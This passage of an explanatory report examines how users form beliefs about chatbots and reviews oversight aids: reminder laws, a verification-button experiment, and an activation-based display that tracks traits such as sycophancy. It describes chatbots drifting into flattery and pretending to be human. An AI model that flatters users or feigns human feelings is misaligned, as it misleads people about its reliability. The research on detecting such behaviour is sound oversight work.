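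Laestadius and Campos-Castillo don't oppose all reminders. They think the harm probably depends on the subject of the conversation, and want research on when companies should send reminders and when they should pause them. Their argument is indirect too, since it draws on findings about attachment, disclosure and loneliness rather than on a trial of reminders. Two of its claims are also hard to reconcile. If users are already fully aware that a chatbot isn't human, a reminder shouldn't make them confide more or feel less attached, unless it does so by bringing that fact back to mind.

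Bores and his critics therefore agree about what users know, but disagree about the effect of reminding them. The privacy panel in Hadi Nezhad and colleagues' study suggests that well-timed prompts can help. It appeared just as students were about to send personal details, and offered to remove them. A notice every three hours, by contrast, isn't timed to any decision and gives the user nothing to do except stop chatting.

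The wording of these reminders also matters. A separate bill on the New York State Senate website would require companies to add that the companion is "unable to feel human emotion". Some accounts of New York's law quote this phrase, but the enacted section doesn't contain it. A reminder that a chatbot isn't human corrects a mistake few users make, but some do believe that it has feelings, which the bill's phrase would address. Users wouldn't learn from either statement how often the chatbot is wrong. Reminding them that they are using a machine might make them rely on it more for sums, since people in one experiment deferred more to advice they thought came from an algorithm.

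The laws won't produce much evidence on these questions. From July 2027, California will require companies to report how often they referred users to crisis services, but not whether reminders changed anyone's beliefs, attachment or behaviour.

California has since gone beyond reminders. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1119* (2026), signed in September, amends the section on reminders and adds a chapter on children's safety. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that the law limits how long minors can talk to chatbots and requires companies to alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. The time limit works regardless of what teenagers think the chatbot is.

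### Checks built into the task

Companies can also make errors easier to catch by building a check into the conversation. Liao and Sundar tested this most directly in a 2026 experiment, reported in *Chat but Verify*. They told 477 participants they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each participant chose one question from a list and received false information in reply, such as the claim that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy in treating cancer.

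The assistant was highly conversational with some participants and less so with others. Liao and Sundar also assigned each person to one of four versions of the interface:

| Version | What the participant saw |
|---|---|
| No check | Only the answer |
| Warning | A small icon warning that the information might be incorrect |
| Optional check | A button for checking whether evidence supported the answer |
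| Compulsory check | A button that the participant had to click before continuing |

Participants found the more conversational assistant more credible, even when its claims were absurd. Liao and Sundar think this is because its style made people less likely to apply what they call the "negative machine heuristic", the belief that machines are mechanical and can't make subjective judgements or detect emotions.

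*Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) reports that the warning icon alone didn't help. Trust fell only among people who clicked to check the answer, and they were also less likely to accept the false claims. Skitka's team found something similar in the flight simulator, where displaying the word "Verify" with every instruction made no difference.

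Nearly half of those who could choose whether to check did so. They may have been more sceptical before they clicked the button, in which case clicking could seem to have caused doubts they already had. Suppose half of a group would rate the assistant's credibility at 3 out of 7 and the other half at 5, and only the first half click. Even if clicking changes nobody's mind, those who clicked will give ratings two points lower than those who didn't.

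The compulsory version avoids this problem because both trusting and sceptical participants had to click. The best estimate of the button's effect is therefore the difference between everyone in that group and everyone who had no check. McVerry's report doesn't give this figure because it combines the results for the two buttons.

The experiment measured perceived credibility and acceptance of false claims, which makes it more relevant to oversight than most studies of explanations. But every answer was false, so the experiment can't show whether people who checked a true answer would still have trusted it. Participants also asked only one question. Someone who has to click the same button 50 times a day may stop reading what it reveals, as people do when a coding agent keeps asking for permission.

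A check also has to give a reliable result. Opening more ordinary websites didn't help participants in the study by Yazan and colleagues. The chatbot linked to its sources, but these made up only 1% of the ordinary web pages participants opened. Participants who consulted other AI tools tended to be more accurate. A second chatbot could be a useful check, though it may make the same mistake as the first if both rely on the same misleading page.

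Marta could go on thinking of her chatbot as a friend and still click a button that compares its summary with her discharge letter. If she kept finding mistakes, her beliefs about the chatbot might change too.

### Showing what the system is doing now

An explanation given once can go out of date within a single conversation, because a chatbot's behaviour can drift. It might start out frank, for example, and become more flattering as the user reveals more about herself. Karny and colleagues built a display to help users notice such changes. It shows how strongly a small language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, is tending towards each of six traits: empathy, toxicity, romance, sophistication, a robotic manner and sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with the user at the expense of honesty).

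The display uses the model's activations, the numbers inside it as it processes text. To find the pattern for sycophancy, the researchers instructed the model to be sycophantic in some replies and honest in others. They averaged the activations for each set and subtracted one average from the other. The result, v, is a direction that points from honest towards sycophantic. After each message from the user, the software takes the activations just before the model starts to reply, a, and measures how far they lie along that direction:

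s = (a · v) / ‖v‖²

Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. If v is (2, 0) and a is (1, 3), the score is (1 × 2 + 3 × 0) / (2² + 0²) = 0.5. The software then rescales the scores so that users can compare traits. A circular chart shows all the traits at once, a second panel shows how one trait has changed during the conversation, and a message reports the largest change since the last turn.

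The 246 participants each had two ten-minute conversations, one with an ordinary assistant and one with a character willing to play any role. Before and after each conversation, they rated the model on the six traits. Nobody saw the display in the first conversation. In the second, 81 again saw no display, 85 saw a static chart, and 80 saw the full display.

The researchers measured the gap between people's ratings and the model's scores, both on a scale from -1 to 1. Talking to the model didn't help in the first conversation, where the typical gap grew from 0.57 to 0.63 for the assistant and from 0.63 to 0.71 for the role-playing character. In the second conversation, people who saw either display came closer to the scores than people who saw none. The effect was modest. If the gaps followed a bell curve, someone with a display would come closer than someone without one about 60% of the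 time. The full version worked better than the static chart.

People who never saw a display became more confident that they could predict the model and said they trusted it more, although their ratings were no better. Participants who did see one didn't become more confident in their predictions. This is useful for oversight because an overconfident user sees less reason to check.

Out-of-date information can mislead users. One person with the unchanging chart noticed that it showed the model as mildly empathetic while the replies seemed "incredibly robotic and uncaring", and correctly trusted the replies. Another used the chart to guide their ratings and called the model mildly sycophantic, although it had scored as strongly honest for most of the conversation.

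But the study measured accuracy against the same scores that the display showed, so participants with the full version could have done better by reading the display. Karny and colleagues reply that people had to judge the whole conversation, which meant combining many readings. That shows participants used the information, but not that they could have predicted the model's behaviour without it.

The scores may also be a questionable standard for judging users' ratings. One participant ignored the display, read the replies and rated the model as empathetic as possible. The model's empathy score had been negative on every turn, so the researchers counted the rating as a large error. Yet the replies read as supportive, and a user who wants to know how a chatbot is treating her might reasonably go by what it writes. The researchers had checked the scores against written instructions that asked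 for a trait at a level from 1 to 10, and found a close match. That match is weaker evidence that the scores are accurate in a long conversation where the wording and the activations seem to disagree.

The study measured beliefs, confidence and stated trust, but not whether users relied on the AI or caught its errors. The six traits do not include factual accuracy, and an honest model can still be wrong about a drug dose. The display would be more valuable if users responded to a rise in sycophancy by checking the next answer, and if that answer was more likely to be wrong.

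### One accurate model or several?

Designers also disagree about what users should believe. Some critics want companies to promote one accurate view of a chatbot, starting with how it behaves. Tech Policy Press' *AI chatbots are emotionally deceptive by design* argues that chatbots should stop pretending to be human, because even mild attachment can lead people to trust them too much. A notice every three hours would do little if the chatbot keeps telling the user between notices that it cares about them.

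In-Mind's *How humans form beliefs about conversational AI* warns that someone who overestimates a chatbot's understanding may rely on it too heavily for legal advice or mental health support, which is a related reason to correct people's beliefs. It contrasts what people do well, such as moral reasoning and adapting to new situations, with what AI does well, such as finding subtle patterns in huge amounts of data. But such broad lessons can quickly become outdated. For example, a user who learned in 2023 that her chatbot couldn't open web pages would be wrong to assume the same of many chatbots now.

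The argument for holding several mental models of AI is that each can be useful for a different purpose. Dennett's stances suit different predictions, and Viana and colleagues think switching between framings helps people cope with a flawed tool.

One compromise is to give users a single account of the system that accommodates the others. Brogan's *Altering our language can help us deal with the intelligence of chatbots* reports on an Imperial College London paper by Murray Shanahan and colleagues, which proposes that people think and talk about chatbots as playing roles. Marta could then say that her chatbot is playing a kind friend, which lets her predict that it will console her without implying that it knows about tablets. She already knows that it is a program, though, and may not keep either idea in mind at midnight.

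The two sides are partly talking about different beliefs. Some are about facts, such as whether a chatbot keeps Marta's messages or can place an order without asking her. These questions each have one right answer for each product at any given time, and she gains nothing from holding two views. Whether she thinks of the chatbot as a tool or a companion is less a question of fact, and companies have less reason to correct her view unless it affects what she checks or reveals.

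The real disagreement is over what the chatbot should do when it does affect those things. A company that wanted to support several framings could make its chatbot warm when a user is lonely and plain when she asks a factual question. Yazan and colleagues found that people accepted more wrong answers from the warm chatbot, which supports using the plain style for facts. But users don't keep the two kinds of conversation separate. Marta might ask about her tablets halfway through describing how frightened she was in hospital. A sudden change of manner could then seem cold, but continued warmth could make her less likely to check the dose.
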